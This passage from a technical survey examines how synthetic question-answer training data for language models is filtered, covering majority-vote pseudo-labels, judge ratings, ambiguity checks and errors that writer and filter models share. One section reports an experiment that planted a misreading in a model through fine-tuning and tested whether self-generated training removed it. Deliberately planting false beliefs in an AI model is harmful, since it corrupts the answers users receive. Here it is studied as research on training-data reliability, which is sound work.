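where the pass rate comes from a fixed model that answers without the document. Because that model never changes, the writer's target doesn't move as it does in SPICE or R-Zero.

The writer is then frozen and produces up to 60,000 questions, which the solver works through from easy to hard:

1. A copy of the solver reads the document and the question and answers eight times.
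2. Its most common answer becomes the gold answer, so this is a pseudo-label.
3. The program discards the question if the share of votes for that answer is below 0.3.
4. The solver answers without the document and earns a reward of 1 for each match.

The copy has the same weights as the solver and changes with it throughout training. The only advantage it has is the document.

This arrangement should improve on both R-Zero, whose voters have no source, and SPICE, which accepts a single answer from the writer. If the writer had stored 379 years, most of the eight readers would get 369 and the vote would correct the answer, whereas a round-trip test could only discard the pair. The vote would not catch an error in the source, however. All eight readers of the astronomy page would see nine planets and vote for nine.

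The threshold is loose, because three votes out of eight (0.375) are enough to pass. The published prompts are for multiple-choice questions, and if there are four options, eight votes fall short only when they split 2–2–2–2. Random guesses would split that way 3.8% of the time, so about 96% of questions answered by guessing would pass. Requiring six votes would cut this to 1.7% but would also remove more hard questions, as the next comparison of rules shows.

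In an ablation with a 4-billion-parameter model, Fan and colleagues had the voters work without the document. The average score fell 1.7 points in mathematics, from 66.7 to 65.0, and 0.5 points in general reasoning, from 34.1 to 33.6. Giving voters the document is the central idea of the method, but it improved scores only modestly. The loss was larger in mathematics, although one might expect a document to matter most for general facts and least for mathematics that a model can work out for itself. The scores don't measure how many gold answers the document corrected, and the loose threshold may have let in many bad ones with or without it.

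A direct comparison by Fan and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They had two models answer questions with and without the document. Among the questions where the two results differed, they counted how often the model did better with the document. A rate of 50% means the document made no difference.

| Document length | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 52.9% | 54.5% |
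| Medium | 54.8% | 60.0% |
| Over 5,000 tokens | 39.2% | 48.7% |
| All lengths | 50.9% | 53.9% |

Documents longer than about 5,000 tokens no longer help the voters, and they make the smaller model's votes noticeably worse. Fan and colleagues suggest that long documents bring in too much irrelevant text. Showing the voters only the part that the question came from might avoid this and would be easy to try. SPICE gives its writer segments of almost 6,000 tokens, so texts of this length are not unusual.

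Despite this, DARC scored about two points higher on average than Fan and colleagues' reproduction of SPICE on each of three base models. The two methods also differ in how they train the writer and order the questions, so the whole gain can't be attributed to the vote.

### Rating a pair instead of solving it

Asking a model to rate the finished pair, as Webscale-RL's final check does, takes less compute. *LongRLVR* (Chen, Shieh and Bing, 2026) relies on such ratings to build training data for models that answer questions about long documents. Qwen3-235B-A22B, a large open model, reads groups of related passages, writes several pairs for each group, and lists the passages that support each answer. The same model then scores the pairs for clarity, correctness and whether the evidence is necessary. The pipeline keeps the highest-scoring pair from each document if it scores above 9 out of 10,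 which left 46,000 pairs.

A cut-off of 9 is only as strict as the model doing the rating. The model can confirm a fact copied from a page by reading the page, but to confirm an answer that takes several steps, it has to solve the problem again, and asking for a rating doesn't guarantee that it will. Choosing the highest score among many candidates also favours pairs that the model overrates. For example, a false answer with a persuasive explanation can score 10 and be chosen over a correct one that scored 9.

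A later step may increase the share of false answers. Before training, Chen and colleagues remove a question as too easy if the model they are about to train, given the full document, produces an answer that the judge rates 8 or higher. If the judge rates it against the gold answer, this step is the reverse of a round-trip consistency check, because it discards the pairs where a second reading agrees with the gold answer. Suppose that 5% of 10,000 pairs have a false gold answer, and that the step removes half of the sound pairs and none of the false ones. That leaves 500 false pairs among 5,250, or 9.5%. Removing easy questions is reasonable, but it would be safer to have a stronger model re-answer the ones that remain.

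### How many attempts have to match

Rastogi, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Aryabhata 2*, had a model solve each question without seeing the stored answer, but they required very little agreement between the two answers. Their questions came from the exam question banks of PhysicsWallah, an Indian education company, not from web text, and some of the stored answers were wrong. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, attempted each question once, and a judge compared its answer with the stored one. About 80% of the questions passed. The model made four more attempts at the rest, and any one match was enough to keep a question, which added another 8%. Sixteen further attempts added 4%. In all, they kept 1.25 million of the 1.36 million questions.

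Extra attempts are meant to rescue hard questions, but they give wrong answer keys more chances too. If a single attempt matches the key with probability q, the chance of at least one match in n attempts is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

The table applies this to five invented pairs and compares it with a strict rule that requires six matches out of eight. It assumes the attempts are independent. All three rounds in *Aryabhata 2* add up to 21 attempts.

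| Pair | One attempt matches | Any of 5 | Any of 21 | At least 6 of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, easy | 90% | over 99% | over 99% | 96% |
| Sound, fairly hard | 60% | 99% | over 99% | 32% |
| Sound, hard | 30% | 83% | over 99% | 1% |
| False, model guesses among four options | 25% | 76% | over 99% | under 1% |
| False, but a mistake the model sometimes makes | 5% | 23% | 66% | under 1% |

With 21 attempts, nearly every sound pair passes, but so does nearly every false one whose answer the model can guess. Even a false answer that appears in only one of twenty attempts passes two times in three. The strict rule rejects almost all of the false answers, but it also rejects two thirds of the fairly hard pairs and nearly all of the hard ones, which are often the pairs the model could still learn the most from.

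No threshold can fix this by itself, because a sound pair with a match rate of 30% and a false one with 25% look almost the same. Both rules ignore useful information in the attempts that don't match. If those attempts give many different answers, the question is probably just hard. If 18 out of 21 attempts give 369 and one gives the stored 379, the stored answer is probably wrong, but a rule that accepts any match would keep the pair.

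In *Aryabhata 2*, the two later rounds admitted about 163,000 questions, or 13% of the final pool. These questions are likely to have wrong keys more often than those that passed on the first attempt, so an audit should sample the rounds separately. Rastogi and colleagues also save the questions that their base model failed four times out of four for the last phase of training, when the solver answers each one 64 to 128 times. Any wrong keys among them could therefore lead to false answers being rewarded many more times.

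### What a filter leaves behind

A filter's effect depends on how many faulty pairs it rejects, how many sound pairs it rejects by mistake, and how many of each there were to begin with. For example, if 1,500 of 10,000 pairs are faulty, a filter that rejects 80% of the faulty pairs and 10% of the sound ones leaves 300 faulty pairs and 7,650 sound ones. The share of faulty pairs falls from 15% to 3.8%.

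In general, if f is the share of faulty pairs at the start, c the share of faulty pairs that the filter catches, and d the share of sound pairs that it discards, the faulty share afterwards is

f(1 − c) / [f(1 − c) + (1 − f)(1 − d)]

| Faulty at the start | Faulty pairs rejected | Sound pairs rejected | Pairs left | Faulty share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 80% | 10% | 7,950 | 3.8% |
| 15% | 50% | 10% | 8,400 | 8.9% |
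| 15% | 80% | 50% | 4,550 | 6.6% |
| 37% | 80% | 10% | 6,410 | 11.5% |

The third row shows that a filter that discards more sound pairs without catching more faulty ones leaves a smaller set with a higher share of faulty ones. The last row starts from the rate at which R-Zero's third-round pseudo-labels disagreed with GPT-4o. The same filter leaves three times the share of faulty pairs there, so a filter that works early in self-play may not be good enough later.

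In the original example, the filter discards 2,050 pairs, 850 of which are sound. As with R-Quest's test, losing these sound pairs matters most if they are mainly hard ones, which they tend to be when the filter keeps a pair only if a model can reproduce its answer.

Running a second filter with the same rates would leave 60 faulty pairs among 6,945, or 0.9%, if its mistakes were independent of the first filter's. They would not be independent if a shared mistake led both models to the same wrong answer. To estimate c and d for a real filter, annotators have to read a sample of the discarded pairs as well as the kept ones, as Alberti and colleagues did in 2019.

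## Filtering out ambiguous and unanswerable questions

Suppose a web page about a textile firm includes the sentence "By 2005 the company employed 340 people". A language model turns it into the question "How many people did the company employ in 2005?" and stores 340 as the gold answer. A model that answers the question again from the page will get 340 every time, so the pair passes whether the filter requires one match or eight. But nobody can tell which company the question is about without the page, as with the question about the astronomy club.

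Re-answering misses this fault because the page supplies the context that the question lacks. Requiring more agreement doesn't help either, because a question that depends this heavily on its page often produces more agreement than a sound question that takes several steps to answer. Adding unrelated documents, as in Search Self-play, exposes the fault only if one of them gives another company's headcount for 2005. Questions about "the study" or "the patient" go undetected for the same reason.

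A filter therefore has to examine the question without the page it was written from. Having a model answer the question this way doesn't reliably reveal missing details, because models tend to fill them in without saying so. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) tested research agents, models that search for information before answering, on queries with key details missing. Every agent most often answered without noticing the gap, rather than stating an assumption or asking for clarification. It is safer to ask a model directly whether the question's wording is complete.

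### What earlier benchmarks measured

Researchers have studied both faults for years, but their definitions don't fully fit training data. For AmbigQA, a 2020 collection of ambiguous search questions, annotators listed every plausible answer they could find in Wikipedia. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026) point out in *Who is the richest club in the championship?* that the annotators were inconsistent in separating clear questions from ambiguous ones.

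AmbigQA includes a question about when the First World War broke out, which could mean politically or militarily. Both readings lead to "1914", so the ambiguity is harmless if the gold answer is the year, but it matters if the gold answer is a particular day. A filter for training data should therefore reject a pair for ambiguity only when the readings lead to different answers.

Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle used a 4-billion-parameter model to classify questions from four benchmarks as fully specified or underspecified. It flagged 15.9% of the questions in TriviaQA and 53.4% of those in FRAMES as underspecified. These percentages are rough, because the classifier was right on only 77% of 150 questions that one of the researchers had checked by hand. If it misclassified both kinds of question equally often, it would flag 23% of a set with no underspecified questions, which is more than it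 flagged in TriviaQA. The two error rates must therefore differ, but the calculation shows that the exact percentages can support only weak conclusions.

SQuAD 2.0 (2018), a reading comprehension benchmark, tests whether a model declines to answer when the passage lacks the answer. By this standard, the question about the company is answerable because the passage contains the number. "Which spacecraft was the first to fly past Jupiter?" is unanswerable from the astronomy page, but it is a good question for a solver that has no page. A filter built to recognise SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions would therefore often keep and discard the wrong questions.

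A newer benchmark shows that questions need a separate check for false premises. For *DECLINECRAFT*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) generated questions about the video game Minecraft that older documentation couldn't answer. A separate model checked that the answers were missing from the older pages. The researchers then reviewed the questions by hand and removed 21 malformed ones, including some about items that aren't in the game, such as steel. The automatic check was unlikely to catch questions about nonexistent items, because no page would answer them.

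### Testing the gold answer against its rivals

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a filter that looks for ambiguity in the answers a model gives. Beam is an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, far larger than most of the solvers described so far. To train it to search the web, the company collected questions from public datasets and vendors and also generated some from Wikipedia. The filter works as follows:

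1. A model attempts each question several times.
2. Any answer that appears more than once and differs from the gold answer becomes a common alternative.
3. A model judges whether the gold answer and the alternative satisfy everything the question asks for.
4. If both do, the question is underspecified. If neither does, it is contradictory. If the model prefers the alternative, the gold answer is probably wrong. The company drops the question in all three cases.

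If a question asks which moon Galileo saw in 1610 and the gold answer is "Io", several attempts would probably give "Ganymede" or "Europa" instead. Those answers are also correct, so the filter drops the question.

It isn't always clear whether a question is ambiguous or its gold answer is false. For example, Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle list as underspecified a quiz question that asks who wrote the piece known as "The Wedding March" or "Here Comes the Bride". The gold answer is Mendelssohn, and the model they tested answered Wagner. Since "Here Comes the Bride" is by Wagner, a judge could reasonably reach either conclusion. A developer needs to decide between them only if they want to repair faulty pairs rather than discard them.

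The filter can also miss an alternative that comes up too rarely. If a model gives a second valid answer in 20% of its attempts, the chance of seeing it at least twice in n attempts is

1 − 0.8ⁿ − n × 0.2 × 0.8ⁿ⁻¹

That is about 50% for eight attempts and 86% for sixteen. The question about the unnamed company may never produce a common alternative, because guesses at a headcount could all differ. The question about the year Voyager 1 landed on Io won't produce one either if every attempt accepts the premise and answers 1979.

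These questions need a test of the wording itself. Reflection AI tests its mathematics and science questions this way, removing those that refer to a missing figure or passage, contradict themselves, leave out an assumption or allow more than one reading. The company also drops web-search questions that its judges grade inconsistently, for example by accepting one answer and rejecting an equivalent one. Either a vague question or a poor judge can cause inconsistent grading. The report doesn't give the number of questions each test removed, so their individual contributions are unknown.

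### Checking whether a wrong option is also right

A multiple-choice question lists its alternatives, so a filter can check each one. Hsia, Lipton and Singh (2026) did this for three sets of evaluation questions in *Joint Constraint Aggregation for Qualifier-Sensitive Retrieval-Augmented QA*. They gave GPT-5.5 the question, the gold answer and one supposedly wrong option, but no source text. The model labelled the option as distinct from the gold answer, "co-correct" (also a defensible answer) or unsure. They removed a question if any of its options was labelled co-correct, but did not remove one because of an unsure label.

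| Source of the wrong options | Questions before | Removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotations in AmbigQA | 875 | 79 | 9.0% |
| A model reading web pages | 715 | 167 | 23.4% |
| Answers that are right at other times | 792 | 118 | 14.9% |

The middle row is the closest to a writer making up options from web text, and it has the highest share, but some of those removals were mistakes. One of the researchers audited 75 of GPT-5.5's decisions, looking up answers where necessary. Of the 53 options the filter let through, only one was clearly co-correct. Of the 22 it rejected, 8 were co-correct, 9 were distinct and 5 remained uncertain.

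The filter therefore seems good at catching second right answers but rejects many options that are only close to right. The sample is small, so the rate of mistaken rejections could be anywhere from about 23% to 61%. The observed rate of missed faults was one in 53, but the true rate could be nearly 10%.

Applying this filter to a four-option training question would take three judgements, one for each wrong option. It would fill a gap in the SPICE prompt, which calls for plausible wrong options but doesn't require the writer to confirm that they are wrong. But Hsia and colleagues used the filter only to clean evaluation sets, so its effect on training is untested.

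### Asking whether a problem can be solved

A model asked only for an answer will usually give one, even if the question has none. In *HEAPA*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) let the model explicitly reject a problem before answering it. During training, their solver writes new mathematics problems by slightly changing the numbers in existing ones, which can make a problem invalid. For instance, changing a triangle's sides from 3, 4 and 6 to 3, 4 and 7 collapses it into a straight line.

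GPT-5-nano, a commercial model from OpenAI, receives the original problem and the new one. It checks whether the new problem is self-contained and well posed, with a single numerical answer. If so, it computes that answer, which becomes the gold answer. Otherwise, it returns no answer, and the program discards the problem.

GPT-5-nano rejected 27.7% of about 281,000 new problems as ambiguous or unsolvable, and the pipeline removed another 3.3% because of their format. A manual audit of 400 accepted problems found wrong gold answers in about five, or 1.2%. The 95% interval is roughly 0.5% to 2.9%, well below the error rates found for most of the pairs described earlier. But questions written from web pages can go wrong in many more ways than these problems, which were small variations on existing ones and all had numerical answers.

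Wang and colleagues did not audit the rejected problems. The ambiguous or unsolvable category contained about 78,000, so even a modest rate of wrong rejections would have removed thousands of sound problems.

### How often people agree with the filters

People have to read some of a filter's rejections to find out how many sound questions it discards. In *RARE*, Cho and Lee (2026) did this for a system that generates test questions from financial reports, patents and laws. GPT-5 writes the questions, and the smaller GPT-5 Nano filters the material at two stages. It first removes incomplete or trivial facts extracted from the documents. Later, it keeps a finished question only if the question makes sense without its document, doesn't contain the answer, requires exactly the chosen facts, is clearly worded and has a unique answer.

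Eight researchers judged 480 items by the same criteria. For each stage, the sample contained 120 items that the filter had rejected and 120 it had passed. Precision is the share of rejected items that the researchers also considered faulty, and recall is the share of all faulty items in the sample that the filter rejected.

| What GPT-5 Nano filtered | Precision | Recall | Sound items among the rejected | Faulty items among the passed |
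|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted facts | 57.5% | 89.6% | 51 of 120 (42.5%) | 8 of 120 (6.7%) |
| Finished questions | 50.8% | 83.6% | 59 of 120 (49.2%) | 12 of 120 (10.0%) |

Nearly half of the rejected questions were sound. Cho and Lee emphasise that only 20 of the 480 items (4.2%) were faulty questions that the filter passed. The share of passed questions that were faulty, 10%, is more relevant to anyone using the questions, because they never see the rejected ones.

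Recall is high partly because half of the sampled questions were ones the filter rejected, and in real use a filter rarely rejects exactly half. The next table varies only the share of questions rejected and keeps the fault rates from the human judgements, which are 50.8% for rejected questions and 10% for passed ones.

| Share of questions rejected | Faulty questions caught | Sound questions lost |
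|---|---|---|
| 20% | 56% | 12% |
| 50% | 84% | 35% |
| 80% | 95% | 69% |

So a filter with these rates that rejects only one question in five would catch little more than half of the faulty ones. Developers who report recall from a balanced sample should also report how much of the full set the filter rejects.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak et al., 2026) reports even more false alarms. The researchers used GPT-4o to remove ambiguous yes/no questions, such as whether one book is longer than another. One of them then labelled 400 newly generated questions without seeing the filter's decisions. GPT-4o flagged 118 questions, 73 of which (62%) the researcher considered clear. It also missed 11 of the 56 questions that the researcher found ambiguous. Because the researcher marked any doubtful question as ambiguous, a less strict reader would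 probably have found more false alarms.

Some filters are less strict. In the *CoDiQ* audit, the share of accepted questions that were faulty was higher than the share of rejected questions that were sound. Some disagreement also comes from the judges. The 480 *RARE* items work out to one researcher per item, except for about 17 that the group discussed. Other readers might have judged some items differently, especially on clarity.

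### Discarding, rewriting or accepting several answers

Discarding a doubtful question is the simplest option when web pages can supply a replacement. But as with the filters for wrong answers, the sound questions lost are likely to be the hard ones. A hard question, like an ambiguous one, produces varied answers, and its wrong options may be nearly right. Such near misses make a question worth asking, and they may well be among the nine distinct options that GPT-5.5 rejected by mistake.

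Combining many strict tests increases the loss of sound tasks. In one review of Beam's software tasks, Reflection AI judges each task three times on each of three criteria and rejects it after a single negative judgement. If each judgement had an independent 2% chance of wrongly rejecting a sound task, the nine judgements would remove about 17% of the sound tasks. Closely related judgements would tend to be wrong on the same tasks, which would reduce this loss but also make the repetition less useful.

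Rewriting keeps the material and suits questions that lack only a detail. If the page names the textile firm, adding its name to the question fixes the problem. Reflection AI uses a fuller version of this to turn posts from online science forums into training questions:

1. A model rewrites a post as one or more self-contained questions and takes a short gold answer from the replies.
2. A model revises each question so that the gold answer is the only correct one, without changing what it asks or hinting at the answer. If it can't, it marks the question as beyond repair.
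3. A model attempts the revised question several times, and the judge used in training grades the attempts.
4. A final review looks at the rejected attempts. If several agree with each other, the gold answer may be wrong. If some are defensible under another reading, the question is still ambiguous. If the judge graded equivalent answers differently, the grading is at fault. Otherwise, the question is probably just hard.

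The last step is especially useful because it can keep hard questions that a test based only on agreement would discard. The report's example of the first step shows why the revision in the second is necessary. A request to derive the moment of inertia of a uniform disk becomes a question about a disk of mass M and radius R, but the question doesn't specify the axis. The answer is MR²/2 for an axis through the centre, perpendicular to the disk, and MR²/4 for an axis along a diameter.

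Rewriting an ambiguous question can also change the fact it tests or give the answer away. To make "Io" the only right answer to the question about Galileo, a writer could ask which of the four moons has active volcanoes, though this tests a different fact. Each further clue makes the answer more certain but also easier to guess.

Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle had a model rewrite underspecified questions while it could see the gold answers. On such questions from HotpotQA, GPT-4o's score, measured by word overlap with the gold answer, rose from 34.6% to 51.8% after the rewriting. The researchers attribute the improvement to clearer questions. To check whether the rewrites leaked answers, they counted the words that the questions shared with the gold answers. The overlap increased but remained very small. This check can't detect a clue that identifies the answer in other words, and the researchers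 acknowledge that some rewrites may have become too easy. For generated pairs, it would be safer to blank out the gold answer in the source page and have the model add only the missing context. Someone should still check a sample of the rewrites for clues.

When a question has several correct answers, storing all of them avoids having to change the question. Suppose that a solver answers the question about Galileo with Io twice, Europa twice and Titan, a moon of Saturn, four times. If only Io is accepted, each Io response has an advantage of +0.75, while the correct Europa responses get −0.25, the same as the wrong Titan responses. If all four moons that Galileo saw are accepted, Io and Europa responses both get +0.5 and Titan responses get −0.5.

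Storing alternative answers works only if the list is nearly complete and contains no false answers. A missing answer still causes false negatives, and a false one earns the solver a reward for being wrong. In the audit by Hsia and colleagues, nine of GPT-5.5's rejections were mistaken. Using its labels to discard questions would only remove usable material in those nine cases, but adding every option it labeled co-correct to the accepted answers would reward wrong answers. Storing alternatives therefore requires a more precise judge than discarding questions does.

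For each question, Cho and Lee list every passage that states the necessary facts, so that a search system isn't penalised for finding a different source. These alternative passages are easier to verify than alternative answers, because GPT-5 Nano only has to confirm that they state the same fact, rather than judge whether two different answers are both right.

Accepting several answers also makes less sense when they come from different readings of the question. If the average distance to the Moon and its closest approach both count, the solver earns the reward without noticing that the question was vague. Adding "average" to the question would be better. A list of accepted answers works when a question has several right answers under one reading, such as the four moons. If a question lacks a name, date or definition that the page can supply, it is better to rewrite it. Questions with a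 false premise are usually best discarded, because correcting the premise produces a different question that needs a new gold answer.

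## Errors that the question writer and the filter share

Almost every filter described so far relies on a language model, often the one that wrote the pairs. Suppose a page reports that a club raised its fee by 20% in 2023 and by another 20% in 2024. A model that tends to add percentages writes a question about how much the fee rose over the two years and stores 40% as the answer. The right answer is 44%, because 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44. When the same model checks the pair by answering the question from the page, it will probably add the percentages again, and the pair will pass.

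Comparing the question writer's answer with the filter's catches most unrelated errors, because these rarely produce the same number. It misses errors that both tend to make, because their wrong answers then agree. Asking the model eight times instead of once doesn't help, since the votes then mostly measure how consistently the model makes the error.

### What shared errors leave in a filtered set

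The earlier example started with 10,000 pairs, 15% of them faulty. A filter that rejected 80% of the faulty pairs and 10% of the sound ones left a set that was 3.8% faulty. In that calculation, every fault was equally easy to catch. Suppose instead that half of the faults come from errors that the filter shares with the writer, and that 90% of those pass the filter.

| Kind of fault | Pairs at the start | Share that passes | Pairs kept |
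|---|---|---|---|
| Shared with the filter | 750 | 90% | 675 |
| Not shared | 750 | 20% | 150 |
| All faults | 1,500 | 55% | 825 |

The filter still keeps 7,650 sound pairs, so 825 of the 8,475 kept pairs are faulty, or 9.7%. In general, if s is the share of faults that are shared, a the share of those that pass, and c the share of the other faults that the filter catches, the share of all faulty pairs that pass is

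s × a + (1 − s)(1 − c)

In this example, the filter misses 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55 of the faults, so it catches only 45%. A developer who tested it on randomly altered answers would measure a catch rate closer to 80%, because random alterations don't resemble the model's own mistakes.

A second filter with the same weakness helps little. It leaves about 638 faulty pairs among 7,523, or 8.5%, compared with 0.9% when its mistakes were independent of the first filter's. Of the remaining faults, 95% are shared ones. The one-half and the 90% are illustrative, and the real values will differ between models and topics.

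### Planting a misreading in the writer

Chauhan and colleagues studied a shared error that they had introduced themselves. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, to misread two phrases. The model treated "at most n" as "fewer than n" and counted "the k-th smallest" from zero, so it returned the third smallest number when asked for the second.

The model then trained on tasks that it wrote itself. In each round, it received 3,000 requests for tasks. For tasks about wording, it wrote a program, an input and a one-sentence description, such as counting the prices in a list that are at most 16. The same model then tried to solve each task eight times, given only the description and the input. The researchers kept tasks where one to seven of the answers matched the program's output, and fine-tuned the model on up to two matching solutions per task.

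The experiment compared gold answers from the writer's own program with gold answers from a program that the original model, without the planted errors, wrote for the same sentence. A control run left out tasks about the two phrases. The table gives the truth rate for "at most" after three rounds. The truth rate is the share of correct responses to held-out questions where the misreading gives a wrong answer.

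| Run | Before training | Writer's own program | Control | Original model's program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong planting, first run | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.58 |
| Strong planting, second run | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Weak planting, first run | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.23 |
| Weak planting, second run | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.29 |

In all 1,302 "at most" tasks that the researchers audited, the output of the writer's program repeated the misreading. Running a program shows what it prints, but not whether the program matches the meaning of the sentence.

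Training on these answers reduced the misreading's share of responses from about 0.92 to 0.81 in the strongly planted runs, but other wrong answers took its place and the truth rate did not rise. A developer who tracked only the misreading would have recorded this as progress. In the weakly planted runs, the misreading's share rose from 0.75 to 0.83 and 0.88.

### Three conditions for a correction

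For a task to correct a false belief directly, it has to meet three conditions:

1. The belief gives a wrong answer to the task. A question about prices at most 16 exposes the misreading only if the list contains 16.
2. The gold answer contradicts the belief, and is true.
3. The solver sometimes gives that answer.

The writer's own program failed the second condition. The misreading of "the k-th smallest" shows how the third can fail. In the first round of one run, the original model's program gave the right answer on 395 of 428 tasks, but the solver misread the phrase almost every time, so only one task reached training. Over six rounds, 73 tasks reached training, and the misreading rate fell only from 1.00 to 0.96. In another run it fell to 0.61, and Chauhan and colleagues could not establish why.

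On the other 33 tasks, the original model made the indexing mistake without any planting. In the weakly planted runs, where the writer worded these tasks differently, the original model made the mistake on 26% to 34% of them. A model chosen because it lacks an error can therefore still make that error on some tasks.

The conditions don't predict how fast a belief will change. The run that admitted nine "at most" tasks in its first round, the fewest of any run, ended with the highest truth rate.

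### New errors in place of the old one

The corrected model rightly counted values equal to the limit, but when the limit wasn't in the list, it often made a new error by counting the next value above it. For example, one response included 17 among the prices that are at most 16. After three rounds of training, 18% to 38% of responses to such lists gave too high a count, compared with 1% to 7% before training.

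In the run that continued for six rounds, the truth rate reached 0.88, but the number of correct answers the model gave on 50 lists without the limit fell from 37 to 23. The old misreading had given the right answer on those lists, because "fewer than 16" and "at most 16" mean the same thing when no price is 16.

The most likely explanation is that the corrections were one-sided. Only 4 of 10,924 "at most" tasks had a list without the limit, so nearly every correction taught the model to count one more value, and the wrong rule fitted almost all of them. Selecting solutions by their final answer may also have contributed, since 95 of the 840 training solutions that the researchers could parse listed a value above the limit and still reached the right total. The researchers can't separate these causes from a third, which is that their planting examples always included the limit.

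Similar shifts followed the correction of errors in Python arithmetic. For instance, the model began to give 9 as the remainder of −90 divided by 9, though the correct remainder is 0. The evidence for these shifts is weaker, because a control run showed some of the same shift and another new rule appeared in only one of two runs.

The researchers then asked the writer for the missing kind of list, but none of the 2,061 tasks they could check contained one. The writer often put the request into the question's wording instead, adding clauses such as "the cap itself does not count". That clause makes the misreading correct, so the original model's program agreed with it. The original model also wrote clauses like this when given the same request. An independent source of answers can't repair such a pair, because it answers the question as written.

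### What carries over to web text

The 100% repetition rate probably doesn't carry over to question-answer pairs written from web text, because Chauhan and colleagues had trained the writer to produce programs that contained the error. They describe the result as close to true by construction. A web page can also correct a fact the model misremembers, but it won't help if the model misreads the page. For example, a writer that takes "at most six guests" to exclude six will make the same mistake when it reads a hotel's rules.

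Most web questions don't come with a program to run, so the closest comparison is the part of the experiment where the writer stated the answer and nothing checked it. This part concerned an error the model already made about how Python rounds numbers ending in .5. When the gold answers came from running the code, the error fell from about 0.61 to 0.04 in both runs. When the writer stated them, the error rose to 0.67 in one run and fell to 0.42 in the other. Of the 60 stated answers to tasks that exposed the error in one first round, 22 were correct, 14 repeated the error and 24 were wrong in some other way.

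The three conditions should carry over to loops like SPICE. For example, a solver that answers "nine planets" on all eight attempts won't learn from the correct gold answer, "eight planets". The new wrong rule is also a reason to test a corrected model on neighbouring questions it used to get right. The exact rates are much less certain to carry over, since the study used one small model, short training runs and fine-tuning on selected solutions instead of reinforcement learning.

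### How often different models make the same mistake

Chauhan and colleagues had planted the error themselves, so they could pick a model without it. Other developers usually don't know which errors their question writer makes, so they have to hope that a second model doesn't share them. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, cite a finding that nine judges were equivalent to only about two independent votes.

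The finding comes from Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026). Nine models from seven families labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences according to whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The reference label was the most common one among 100 people. For every two models, Kohli calculated the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if both models fail on exactly the same items. The average was 0.391. For k judges with an average correlation of r, the number of independent votes is

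k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With nine judges, this is 9 / 4.128, or about 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation can't raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The majority vote of the nine model judges was right on 72.0% of the items, while independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

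These figures may overstate the problem for short answers, because judges choosing among only three labels can easily make the same mistake. People also disagreed about many of the items, so some "errors" were defensible readings. But the nine judges were worth only 2.67 independent votes even on items where at least 80% of people agreed.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models answered a factual multiple-choice question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. So if the question writer stores a tempting wrong option as the gold answer, several models may confirm it. This is more of a concern with SPICE because its prompt calls for tempting options.

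*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong, so a better model won't necessarily be a more independent filter. Rewording the question isn't a reliable way to catch errors either. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026), among cases where a model was consistent but wrong, it gave the same wrong answer to all three variants of the question 77.7% of the time.

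The same weakness affects filters that examine how the votes split. *Learning What to Practice* (Wei, Ding and colleagues, 2026) presents DiagEvo, which trains a model on mathematics questions that the model writes without documents. The solver answers each question 12 times. The question passes if the most common answer has between 25% and 75% of the votes and at least 1.6 times as many as the runner-up. If eight responses to the fee question give the false answer, 40%, and four give the true answer, 44%, the false answer has 67% of the votes and twice as many as the true one. The question then passes, and the false answer becomes its pseudo-label.

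Wei and colleagues acknowledge that a shared error can receive strong agreement and pass their filter. They had people verify reference answers for 200 generated questions. After five rounds, the solver's majority answer was right on 65% with a simpler version of the method and on 75% with the full version. The extra filtering accounted for three percentage points of that ten-point difference.

### Remedies and what they cost

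The remedy that needs the least computation is to filter with a model from another family, which has to generate one more answer per pair. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models tended to accept wrong solutions from themselves and from other models in their family, and that this tendency was stronger when the two models were more similar. Strong reasoning models gained most from checks by models from another family.

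Kohli found a much smaller difference. Errors correlated at about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 across families, and in each of the three most similar pairs of models, the two models came from different companies. The studies may disagree because their tasks differed, since Kohli's judges labelled sentences rather than checking one another's solutions. Using a filter from a different family than the question writer is worth the small cost, but developers shouldn't assume that the two models' errors will be independent. If changing families cut the shared faults in the earlier example from half of all faults to a quarter, 6.8% of the kept pairs would still be faulty.

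*Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, uses answers known to be wrong to compare how often a model accepts its own errors and those of other models. It adjusts for how readily each model accepts answers in general and how persuasive each model's errors are. A developer could run the same test on faulty pairs from an audit to see whether a filter is especially likely to miss its own mistakes.

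Rebuilding the gold answer from other documents takes more work, because every question needs several searches and more reading. Sainju, Jarosz and colleagues (2026), in *A corrective agentic hybrid RAG and an operations-grounded evaluation*, did this for 50 test questions about an X-ray facility at Argonne National Laboratory. A language model writes each question and a draft answer from one record, but the draft is used only to clarify the question. The facility's records are then searched in three separate ways, by keyword, by similarity of meaning and through a knowledge graph. The combined results are used to produce a new gold answer with citations.

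This remedy is the most likely of those here to catch a false source. For the outdated astronomy page, a search would find other pages that give eight planets. But a language model still has to read the evidence, and it could repeat the mistake of adding the two 20% rises. Web pages also copy from one another, so several can contain the same mistake. Sainju and colleagues have not yet validated their answers with human experts, and they built the questions for evaluation, so the effect on training is unknown.

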